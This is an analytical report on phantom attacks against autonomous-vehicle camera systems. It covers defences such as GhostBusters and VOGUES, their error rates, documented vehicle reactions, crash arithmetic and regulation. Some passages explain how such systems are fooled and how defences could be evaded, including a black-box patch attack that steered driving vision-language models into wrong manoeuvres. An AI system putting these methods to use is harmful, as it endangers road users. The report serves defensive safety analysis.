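The researchers next measured how often phantoms succeeded against seven advanced sign detectors, with and without GhostBusters. Without it, the success rate ranged from 81.2% to 99.7%. With it, they report a rate of 0.01% in one passage and an average drop from about 90% to less than 1% in another.

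The other results make "less than 1%" much more plausible than 0.01%. At the threshold with no false positives, GhostBusters missed 0.6% of phantoms. If the detectors accepted 81.2% to 99.7% of those, about 0.5% to 0.6% of all phantoms would succeed. A rate of 0.01% would require GhostBusters to catch nearly every phantom that a detector accepted.

The smaller figure may be a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake, since 0.01 as a fraction is 1%. It could also come from a different threshold. The researchers tested both a tuned threshold and the default of 0.5, and a threshold that rejects more objects catches more phantoms. In that case, the 0.01% and the claim of no false positives might not hold at the same threshold. The more reliable result is that the share of phantoms getting past the detector fell from roughly nine in ten to fewer than one in a hundred.

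### Why no errors in the test can mean many on the road

A false positive here means that GhostBusters rejects a real sign, which the car may then ignore. The researchers accept that even a low rate of such errors could make the system impractical, so they tuned it for zero. But raising the threshold until no real sign exceeds it will produce zero false positives on any set of test images, and a zero reached this way doesn't show how often GhostBusters would reject new signs.

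If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent real signs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and it is approximately 3/n. The 5,108 test images included phantoms as well as real signs. The upper bound would be about 6 in 10,000 even if all of the images had been real signs, and about 12 in 10,000 if half were.

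The bound stays the same when the threshold is set just above the highest-scoring real sign in the test. A new real sign is as likely as any of the n tested signs to have the highest score, so it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding that threshold. For 5,108 real signs, the expected error rate is therefore about 2 in 10,000, even though the test produced no errors.

Suppose a million cars use the system and each passes 50 signs a day. At 2 errors in 10,000, they would wrongly reject about 10,000 real signs a day, or about 30,000 at the upper bound of 6 in 10,000. If one sign in a million were a phantom, the cars would pass 50 phantoms a day and reject nearly all of them. At the lower error rate, they would also reject about 200 real signs for every phantom.

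These figures apply if the car judges each sign only once. A car that checked a sign in several frames could ignore an isolated error, which would help if errors were random. It would help less with a dirty sign or one in an unusual place, because the cause of the error would still be there in the next frame.

Similar frames also make the test weaker than its size suggests. If the real images showed only 200 different signs, and each sign produced the same result in every frame, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the researchers would need about three million independent real signs without an error. A university team with one dashcam could not collect that many, though a carmaker could by using footage from its customers' cars.

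The consequences of an error depend on how the car uses GhostBusters. It can check every object or only those that seem to require urgent action. Checking only urgent objects produces fewer errors, but each is more likely to matter. A car could also slow gently for a suspicious stop sign while it examines more frames. This would weaken the protection against phantoms but make it less dangerous to reject a real sign by mistake.

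### Billboards, print and daylight

The advertisement that stopped the Tesla was on a screen, but the phantoms in the GhostBusters test all came from a projector. A screen, a printed advertisement and a projection leave different evidence in the camera image. So does a real electronic sign, which the system should accept. The table lists the evidence one would expect in each case, not test results.

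| Clue | Projection on bricks | Digital billboard | Printed advertisement | Real electronic sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Adds light to the wall | Emits light | Reflects light | Emits light |
| Surface | Bricks show through | Smooth or dotted | Smooth | Dotted |
| Context | Wall, no post | Surrounded by an advertisement | Surrounded by an advertisement | Post or overhead frame |
| Depth | Moves with the wall | Moves with the screen | Moves with the billboard or bus | Moves separately from the background |

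The light network should still flag a phantom shown on a digital billboard, but the surface network would have no bricks or leaves to detect. That could weaken detection, because the surface network was the best single network in the test. The context network's training also did little to prepare it for billboards. Its examples of places where a sign doesn't belong were random stretches of road without one, and few of those would have contained a large advertisement around the blanked area.

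Depth should work better because a billboard moves across the picture as one flat surface, and a stop sign in its corner moves with the rest of the advertisement. The measurement only works while the car is moving, and at very low speed the shifts between frames may be too small to use. It also requires two frames that contain the sign, but this is a minor limitation because a half-second phantom appears in about 15 frames.

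The light clue can mislead a network when a phantom is printed. The speed limit in the *bAdvertisement* lottery advertisement reflected light much as a real sign does, so a network that had learned that phantoms emit light would be more likely to accept it as real. It was also printed on a smooth surface, which leaves context and depth as the main evidence against it.

In the training footage, headlights and street lamps lit the real signs. A real sign in direct sun can be far brighter than anything in that footage, so the light network might mistake it for a phantom. Sunlight also washes out projections but not billboards, so daytime phantoms are most likely to appear on billboards, which the test left out.

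The researchers advise developers to identify the cases missing from a model's training data, test the model on similar ones and retrain it. GhostBusters needs the same testing and retraining. Adding daytime footage, screens and printed advertisements to its training data would be straightforward, and its small networks would take little compute to retrain.

### From signs to pedestrians

The patent application claims the method for signs, pedestrians, vehicles, obstacles and traffic lights, but its test results cover only signs. The clues would not be equally useful for detecting phantom pedestrians and phantom signs.

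Depth should be more useful. In the camera's view, a person standing on the road has nearby asphalt behind their feet and distant scenery behind their head. As the car approaches, the head shifts relative to that scenery, whereas a figure projected onto the road moves exactly as the road surface does. The researchers also expect the depth network to detect projected three-dimensional objects more easily than projected signs.

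Surface and context should be less useful for pedestrians than for signs. Every stop sign has nearly the same colours and texture, but clothes can have any pattern, including one that resembles bricks or leaves. Signs stand in predictable places, while a pedestrian may be anywhere, and braking matters most when the pedestrian is somewhere unexpected. A network that had learned to treat people in the middle of a motorway as likely phantoms would be dangerous when someone got out of a broken-down car.

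The acceptable error rate is also much lower for pedestrians than for signs. If the car ignores a real stop sign, the driver may still see it, and other traffic may have time to react. If it ignores a pedestrian just ahead, there may be no time for anyone to react. A false positive rate of 6 in 10,000 would be hard to defend for signs and unacceptable for emergency braking.

### Real signs that emit light

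Drivers must obey electronic speed limit signs and portable signs at roadworks, even though these emit light as billboards and projected phantoms do. The signs often show a lower limit because of fog, a crash or workers on the road, so rejecting one as a phantom could be particularly harmful.

The footage from city streets at night probably contained few or no electronic signs. GhostBusters might accept such signs because their position and movement look normal, or reject them because of their light. No published result shows which. If 1% of road signs were electronic and the system rejected half of those, that alone would produce 50 false positives per 10,000 signs, about eight times the upper bound calculated from the test.

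One remedy is to add electronic signs to the training data and label them as real. The light network would then learn that emitting light does not make a sign fake, but it would also become less useful for detecting phantoms on billboards. A real electronic sign and a phantom on a billboard should differ mainly in context and depth. In the ablation study, the context and depth networks together caught 72.5% of projected signs, compared with 99.4% for all four networks. The test did not include billboards, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that accepting electronic signs would make phantoms on screens considerably harder to catch.

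The patent application also mentions examining how the object reflects light from a lamp or camera flash. A standard road sign would brighten sharply because of its reflective coating, while a picture on a screen would not. The test could therefore confirm that a standard sign was real. An electronic sign might also fail to brighten, so the test could not distinguish it from a phantom.

### PhaDe, DeGhost and VOGUES

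*PhaDe* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of detecting phantom attacks on autonomous vehicles. *DeGhost* (IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) also defends the recognition systems of autonomous vehicles against phantoms. A fair comparison with GhostBusters would require running all three on the same images with the same limit on false positives, because one difficult real sign can change a score completely, as the ablation study showed.

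*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles, cites PhaDe and a third defence from 2024, VOGUES. Unlike PhaDe, VOGUES is designed for attacks on the tracker, which make the system lose a real object or place it in the wrong position. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), who designed VOGUES, state that it cannot detect attacks that create false objects, and cite the phantom study as an example of such attacks.

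VOGUES finds the parts of each object, such as a pedestrian's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers, and draws a box around each set of parts. It then tries to pair each box with exactly one box from the object detector or tracker. Two boxes can form a pair if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. If an attack moves the tracker's box away from a pedestrian, the box around the pedestrian's parts has no match, and VOGUES raises an alarm.

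A projected pedestrian passes this check because the picture also has a head and limbs, so VOGUES finds a set of parts that matches the detector's box. VOGUES also has a network that checks whether the parts move plausibly over time, but it is meant to catch the distorted poses that result when an attacker tries to fool the part-finding software. Muller and colleagues suggest extending the system to road signs by using a sign's corners as its parts, but this would not help against a phantom stop sign, which also has eight corners.

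VOGUES did well against the attacks it was built for. In digital tests, it detected 99.49% of attacks involving pedestrians and all of those involving vehicles. In 101 videos of physical attacks, it detected all of those involving pedestrians and about 91% of those involving vehicles. It raised false alarms in 1.78% of 1,600 normal driving samples and 2.98% of 1,442 surveillance samples. The abstract by Muller and colleagues gives an overall false positive rate of 3.29%, but an overall rate cannot be higher than both separate rates. If those are right, it should be about 2.3%.

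These tests also suggest that evading a defense is harder with a projector than with digital edits. When Muller and colleagues let an attacker who knew about VOGUES change the digital images without limit, the attacker could always find a pattern that evaded it. When they projected such patterns in the real world, VOGUES detected every attack that had fooled the tracker, because other light had washed out much of the pattern. They estimated that a projector strong enough to overcome this in daylight would cost about $375,000. An attacker who added a calculated pattern to a projected phantom to fool GhostBusters would face the same difficulty, though it would be much smaller on a billboard.

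*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* describes a defence against a different kind of false object, the lens ghosts that a projector can create inside a camera. The software checks whether a ghost overlaps a detected object, then uses consistency over space and time to remove false alarms. In the worst case, its equal error rate was 5%, meaning that at one threshold it missed 5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of normal objects. The defence would not help against phantoms, because a picture on a wall or screen produces no ghost in the lens.

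| Defence | Main clue | Test conditions | Result | Suitable for phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostBusters | Light, surface, context and depth | Projected signs at night | 99.4% caught, no false positives in the test | Yes, for projected signs |
| VOGUES | Match between an object and its parts | Digital images and 101 physical videos | About 97% caught on average, 1.78% false positives in driving | No |
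| Lens-ghost defence | Ghost overlapping an object | Projector aimed at three cameras | 5% equal error rate at worst | No |

Newer camera defences have mostly addressed other problems. The 2025 and 2026 systems described in earlier sections remove flare from emergency lights, restore signs covered in invisible stripes or detect infrared light. They all deal with interference in the picture, which a phantom on a billboard does not cause because the camera is recording the billboard correctly.

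No carmaker or supplier has announced that it uses GhostBusters or a similar detector. Nassi and colleagues kept Tesla and Mobileye informed by email from early May to 19 October 2020 and published their study that November. Their patent application appeared in January 2023, but it is not evidence that any car uses the detector. Manufacturers rarely describe their recognition software in detail, so one could have added a similar check without saying so. Outsiders could test a current car by showing it phantoms, but they could not tell from a failed attack whether a phantom detector, a map or a better-trained object detector had stopped it.

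## Which vehicles are vulnerable and how dangerous the reaction is

Published phantom tests cover two commercial driver-assistance systems (the Mobileye 630 PRO and Tesla's Autopilot) and one small research robot. The latest Tesla test was in 2020, so claims about cars on sale today rely on indirect evidence.

### Systems tested with phantoms

| System | Version | Published | Phantom | Reaction |
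|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Add-on unit | 2019 | Speed limits from a projector, including one on a drone | False limit on the display |
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Add-on unit | 2020 | Road sign in a digital advertisement | False notification |
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Add-on unit | 2022 | Speed limit in a printed advertisement | False limit on the display |
| Tesla Model X | Hardware 2.5 | 2020 | Projected pedestrian | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
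| Tesla Model X | Hardware 2.5 | 2020 | Projected lane lines | Crossed into the oncoming lane |
| Tesla Model X | Hardware 2.5 | 2020 | Projected car | Identified it as a real car |
| Tesla Model X | Not specified | 2020 | Stop signs projected for 1 to 24 frames | Detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 ms |
| Tesla Model X | Hardware 3 | 2020 | Half-second stop sign in an advertisement on a television | Stopped in the road |
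| Yahboom ROSMaster X3 robot | ResNet-18 steering model | 2026 | Projected lane lines | Steering shifted |

These tests show that both commercial systems treated phantoms as real and that a phantom could change the Tesla's speed or direction. The Tesla road tests have no published success rates, so they do not show how often this would happen. Hardware 2.5 and hardware 3 refer only to the car's computer. Tesla has changed the software many times since the tests, so a Model X with the same computer might now react more readily, less readily or not at all.

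### How Tesla and Mobileye responded

The researchers contacted both companies through their bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. Threatpost dates the contact from early May to October 2019. Nassi and colleagues give the end date as "October 19" on their project page. The "19" must be the year, because Threatpost described the exchange in February 2020.

Mobileye denied any vulnerability, and Tesla declined to comment on a car whose configuration the team had changed. The researchers said the experimental stop-sign code that prompted Tesla's objection later disappeared from the car's firmware.

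Tesla's objection is weaker for the advertisement test. The Next Web reported that in 2020 Tesla released a feature to customers that reacted to stop signs and traffic lights, and *Demo* does not describe any change to the configuration of the car that stopped.

By October 2020, Tesla was answering that Autopilot is only for fully attentive drivers. In the WIRED article that Ben-Gurion University reposted, Mirsky argued that researchers must try to reduce the threat despite Tesla's warnings, because people use Autopilot without paying full attention. Neither company answered WIRED's own request for comment.

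Tesla's reply addresses who is responsible for the car but not whether a picture can cause a false detection by its camera. The reply is reasonable for the lane test, in which the driver took over, but weaker for sudden braking, because an attentive driver can cancel the braking only after it has begun and cannot control how closely the car behind is following.

### Accidental reactions by later cars

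The television in the advertisement test stood in the middle of a closed road, so the test did not show whether a Tesla would react to a roadside billboard. In April 2021, Tesla owner Andy Weedman found that his Model 3 did. On Autopilot, it kept braking at a spot with no stop sign because of a billboard reminding drivers to stop for school buses. The billboard showed a police officer and a stop sign, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. In a video described by Futurism, the car slowed from 35 mph to a complete stop.

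This is strong evidence that an ordinary billboard could stop a Tesla running 2021 software at normal road speed. It doesn't show whether a brief image could do the same, because the printed sign stayed in view throughout the approach. Jalopnik also points out that a car trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might ignore a real one standing in front of a billboard.

The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* describes a Li Auto L9 that was travelling at just under 50 mph on an expressway in China when it passed under an advertisement for vans and braked hard. Another vehicle reportedly ran into the back of it, without serious injuries. Li Auto confirmed that the system had mistaken the picture for a real vehicle and promised to improve the software, whereas Mobileye in 2019 had not treated accepting a picture as an error to fix.

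The L9 is also the best evidence that extra sensors do not always prevent such errors. Every version has radar and ultrasonic sensors, and the most expensive one also has lidar, though The Autopian does not specify which version crashed. The radar readings may have been consistent with the camera's error, because a billboard over the road is a large solid object and a radar that measures height poorly can place it in the car's path.

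Other cases are less serious or less certain. Schrader's *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* describes a Model 3 that mistook the lettering on a petrol station's flag for a red light. The story of a Tesla slowing for a Burger King sign is weaker evidence because it comes from the chain's advertising campaign. The Jalopnik writer had once fooled a Mazda's sign recognition with marker pens and a misspelled sign, so the weakness is not confined to Tesla, Li Auto and Mobileye.

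According to CarExpert, the Waymo cars that stopped for a stop sign on Jason Carr's T-shirt drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Hiding the shirt removes the sign but not the person, so if he stayed in the same place while he hid it, the cars had been reacting at least partly to the picture.

### Current Teslas, robotaxis and models that steer from images

No published study appears to have tested phantoms on a recent version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Waymo or any other robotaxi. The results from 2020 do not show whether these systems are vulnerable.

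Recent versions of Full Self-Driving use neural networks that turn camera images into driving commands, with much less hand-written code in between. These networks learn largely from recordings of human driving. People drive past stop signs on billboards, so a network with enough examples could learn to do the same, without anyone labelling the signs as fake. But the recordings probably don't include a stop sign that appears for half a second in an advertisement, so it is hard to predict how the network would respond to one.

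Researchers have attacked models of this general kind with optimised patches. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) targeted vision-language models, which process images and text together and can explain a driving decision in words. The researchers first had another model write a false but coherent account of the scene, in which a misread object leads to a wrong manoeuvre. They then adjusted the image until a separate model, which measures how well pictures match texts, scored it as a close match to that account.

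In tests on real vehicles, the share of the route they completed fell by 61.11%, and one vehicle drove straight into an obstacle vehicle carrying the patches. The attack needed no access to the target model. It shows that being able to reason about a scene does not by itself protect a car from misleading pictures. But an ordinary picture of a stop sign might not affect the same models this way.

Passengers in some robotaxis also could not override a false stop by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and that the vehicles have no permanently attached pedals or steering wheel. The car's software or a remote operator would have to correct the error.

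### From a false lane line to a steering error

The only phantom test on a model that goes straight from images to steering used a small robot. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, published in March 2026, describes the test. The robot's camera records 30 frames a second, and a neural network estimates the point the robot should aim for in each frame. A simple controller converts the horizontal position of that point into a steering command. The robot has no object detector, tracker or second sensor.

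The researchers projected false lane lines onto the track and measured how far the robot's steering command departed from its average in normal driving. Over ten runs, the mean departure was 0.274 with the phantom lines and 0.018 without them, on the robot's own steering scale. Overwriting the steering commands directly, a much more intrusive attack, produced a departure of 0.723.

The published 95% confidence interval for the phantom is 0.226 to 0.322. Ten runs with the reported variation would give a wider interval, about 0.18 to 0.36, but even its lower end is ten times the normal value. The phantom did not slow the robot's computer, so a monitor that checked only for delays or dropped frames would not detect it.

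The false lines therefore changed the steering, but the researchers did not measure lane departures, collisions or recovery, so the experiment does not establish whether the lines would have caused an accident. The robot moved at 1 to 2 metres a second under controlled lighting, and the projection stayed on for eight seconds, so it was not a split-second phantom.

On a full-sized car, the consequences of a steering error depend heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) with 0.9 metres between each side and the edge of its lane, and false lines make it follow a curve with a radius of 500 metres. At speed v on a curve of radius R, a car moves v²t²/(2R) sideways in t seconds, which here is 0.9t² metres. It drifts 23 centimetres in half a second, reaches the edge of the lane after one second and has moved 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane,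 after two.

If the lines vanish after half a second and the car corrects just as firmly, it drifts another 23 centimetres before it points straight again, but stays in its lane. A brief false lane may therefore cause a clear perception error while hardly affecting how the car drives. A brief false stop sign is more dangerous in this respect because a car that remembers signs can keep braking after the image disappears.

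### From a false stop to a rear-end crash

The main danger of a false stop is being hit from behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 65 mph, one second apart, which is a gap of 29 metres. A phantom makes the front car brake at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. The driver behind starts braking equally hard 1.5 seconds later.

During that 1.5 seconds the gap shrinks by 9 metres, to 20 metres, and by the end of it the front car is travelling 12 metres a second slower than the rear car. Once both cars are braking equally hard, the gap keeps closing at that speed. The rear car hits the front one 1.7 seconds later at a relative speed of 43 km/h (27 mph).

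| Change to the example | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Crash at a relative speed of 43 km/h |
| Gap of two seconds (58 metres) | No crash, 14 metres to spare |
| Both cars at 35 mph, still one second apart | Crash at 40 km/h |
| Front driver stops the braking after one second and holds that speed | No crash, gap falls to 17 metres |
| Front car brakes half as hard, to a complete stop | No crash, gap falls to 20 metres |
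| Front car loses only 15 mph, over two seconds | No crash, gap falls to 23 metres |

When both cars brake equally hard to a stop, the rear driver needs a gap at least as long as their reaction time. Many drivers on busy roads leave less than 1.5 seconds. Automatic emergency braking in the rear car could help, because it may react before the driver does.

The front driver can also prevent the crash, but in the original example they must override the braking within about 2.4 seconds and hold the speed the car has reached by then. A driver who missed the phantom does not know that the braking is false, and could reasonably hesitate in case the system has detected a real danger they overlooked.

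At a one-second gap, the impact is nearly as severe at 35 mph as at 65 mph. The type of road matters more once the car has stopped. The next driver, with the same reaction time and braking, needs 39 metres to stop from 35 mph but 96 metres from 65 mph, and a loaded lorry needs considerably more. Drivers in a town also expect cars ahead to stop, whereas drivers on a motorway may take a while to realise that the lights ahead belong to a stationary car.

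### What investigations of phantom braking found

The Tesla incidents that NHTSA investigated were the milder kind. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists no crashes among about 25,900 incidents, and the typical car slowed by 10 to 20 mph without stopping or leaving its lane. NHTSA concluded that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to lead to a collision. That agrees with the last row of the table, in which the gap shrinks by only 6 metres.

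Zero collisions in 25,900 events would put the risk below about 1 in 8,600 per event, with 95% confidence, if the incidents were independent and the records complete. That limit is less certain in practice because the incidents came from complaints and company data, and some collisions may have gone unrecognised. Reuters reported that only three incidents had reached the agency in the first half of 2026.

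That low risk applies to brief slowing, not to a phantom that stops the car. The investigation also excluded automatic emergency braking, which has a worse record, as the Honda cases described earlier suggest. The Li Auto collision also followed emergency braking. A phantom's danger therefore depends largely on which function it triggers.

### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

In October 2025, two people died after their Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes and other vehicles hit them. No one has alleged that either car was attacked, but the crashes show that stopping in fast traffic can be fatal, whatever the cause.

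The first crash involved a 2020 Model 3 on Interstate 4 in Florida, at about 9.25 pm on 6 October. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that a lorry driver tried to avoid the car but clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. The Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped. The second crash, on 31 October, involved another 2020 Model 3 on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A pickup truck struck it from behind just after 3 am, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

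Electrek connected both crashes to reports Tesla filed with NHTSA. For the Florida crash, it matched the city, the model, the month and the time to within minutes. In both reports, Tesla recorded the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions and software versions as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drivers were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

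Electrek suspects that phantom braking caused the Florida crash but accepts that a medical emergency could also explain it, with the system holding the car in place. The Next Web describes another possibility, that the driver kept ignoring warnings to pay attention and Full Self-Driving brought the car to a controlled stop, which may leave a car stationary in its lane.

The complaints that NHTSA investigated are weak evidence that phantom braking caused the crash, because those cars slowed without stopping. But Weedman's car stopped completely for a billboard, so a false detection remains possible. American rules require a report if the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so listing it as "engaged" does not establish that it stopped the car. The data Tesla withheld could probably show whether it did.

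### Deliberate phantoms outside research

In February 2020 the Ben-Gurion researchers told Threatpost that nobody had encountered a phantom attack outside research. No malicious attack appears to have become public since. The billboards hijacked in 2026 showed pornography and political messages, not road signs.

Carr's use of a T-shirt to stop driverless cars on public roads comes closest to a phantom attack. It meets most of the definition, but he did it openly, to make a video. It shows that someone with no technical skill can deceive a commercial robotaxi with a picture, though they have to stand beside the road in full view of its cameras.

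### Braking and cybersecurity rules in late 2026

Besides the steel-plate test described earlier, the new American braking standard has a second false-activation test, in which the car drives between two parked vehicles. Neither test uses a picture, so a car that braked for every pedestrian pictured on a billboard could pass both. The standard does not become binding until September 2029.

UN Regulation 152, which applies to new cars in Europe, requires manufacturers to design emergency braking systems to avoid braking when no collision is imminent. The regulation's example scenarios are ordinary traffic situations, such as a vehicle ahead turning off the road, and do not include deliberate deception.

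Both sets of rules cover automatic emergency braking. A Tesla on Autopilot uses a different function when it stops for a false stop sign, so the false-activation tests would not apply to the best-known phantom attack. In Europe, UN Regulation 171 covers systems like Autopilot. The Next Web reports that the Dutch vehicle authority used it to approve the supervised version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving on 10 April 2026, after 18 months of assessment. The authority kept its reasoning confidential at Tesla's request, so the public cannot check whether it considered false signs. An EU-wide vote was due in October.

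UN Regulation 155, a cybersecurity rule that has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the risks of attack on each type of vehicle. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors but does not name projected or displayed images. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, and after the publications of 2020 it would be hard to argue that phantoms are not one. A manufacturer could still argue that a phantom does not interfere with the sensor, because the camera records the scene correctly, and the regulation sets no test to settle this.

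The United States has no binding federal cybersecurity standard for cars. NHTSA's voluntary guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), is more specific than the UN list. It advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs and attempts to trigger false detections in machine-learning systems.

NHTSA can still require a recall when it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if no standard covers the function. It could use that power on a car that stops too readily for pictures. It would first have to show that the resulting danger was serious, and it closed its Tesla investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low.
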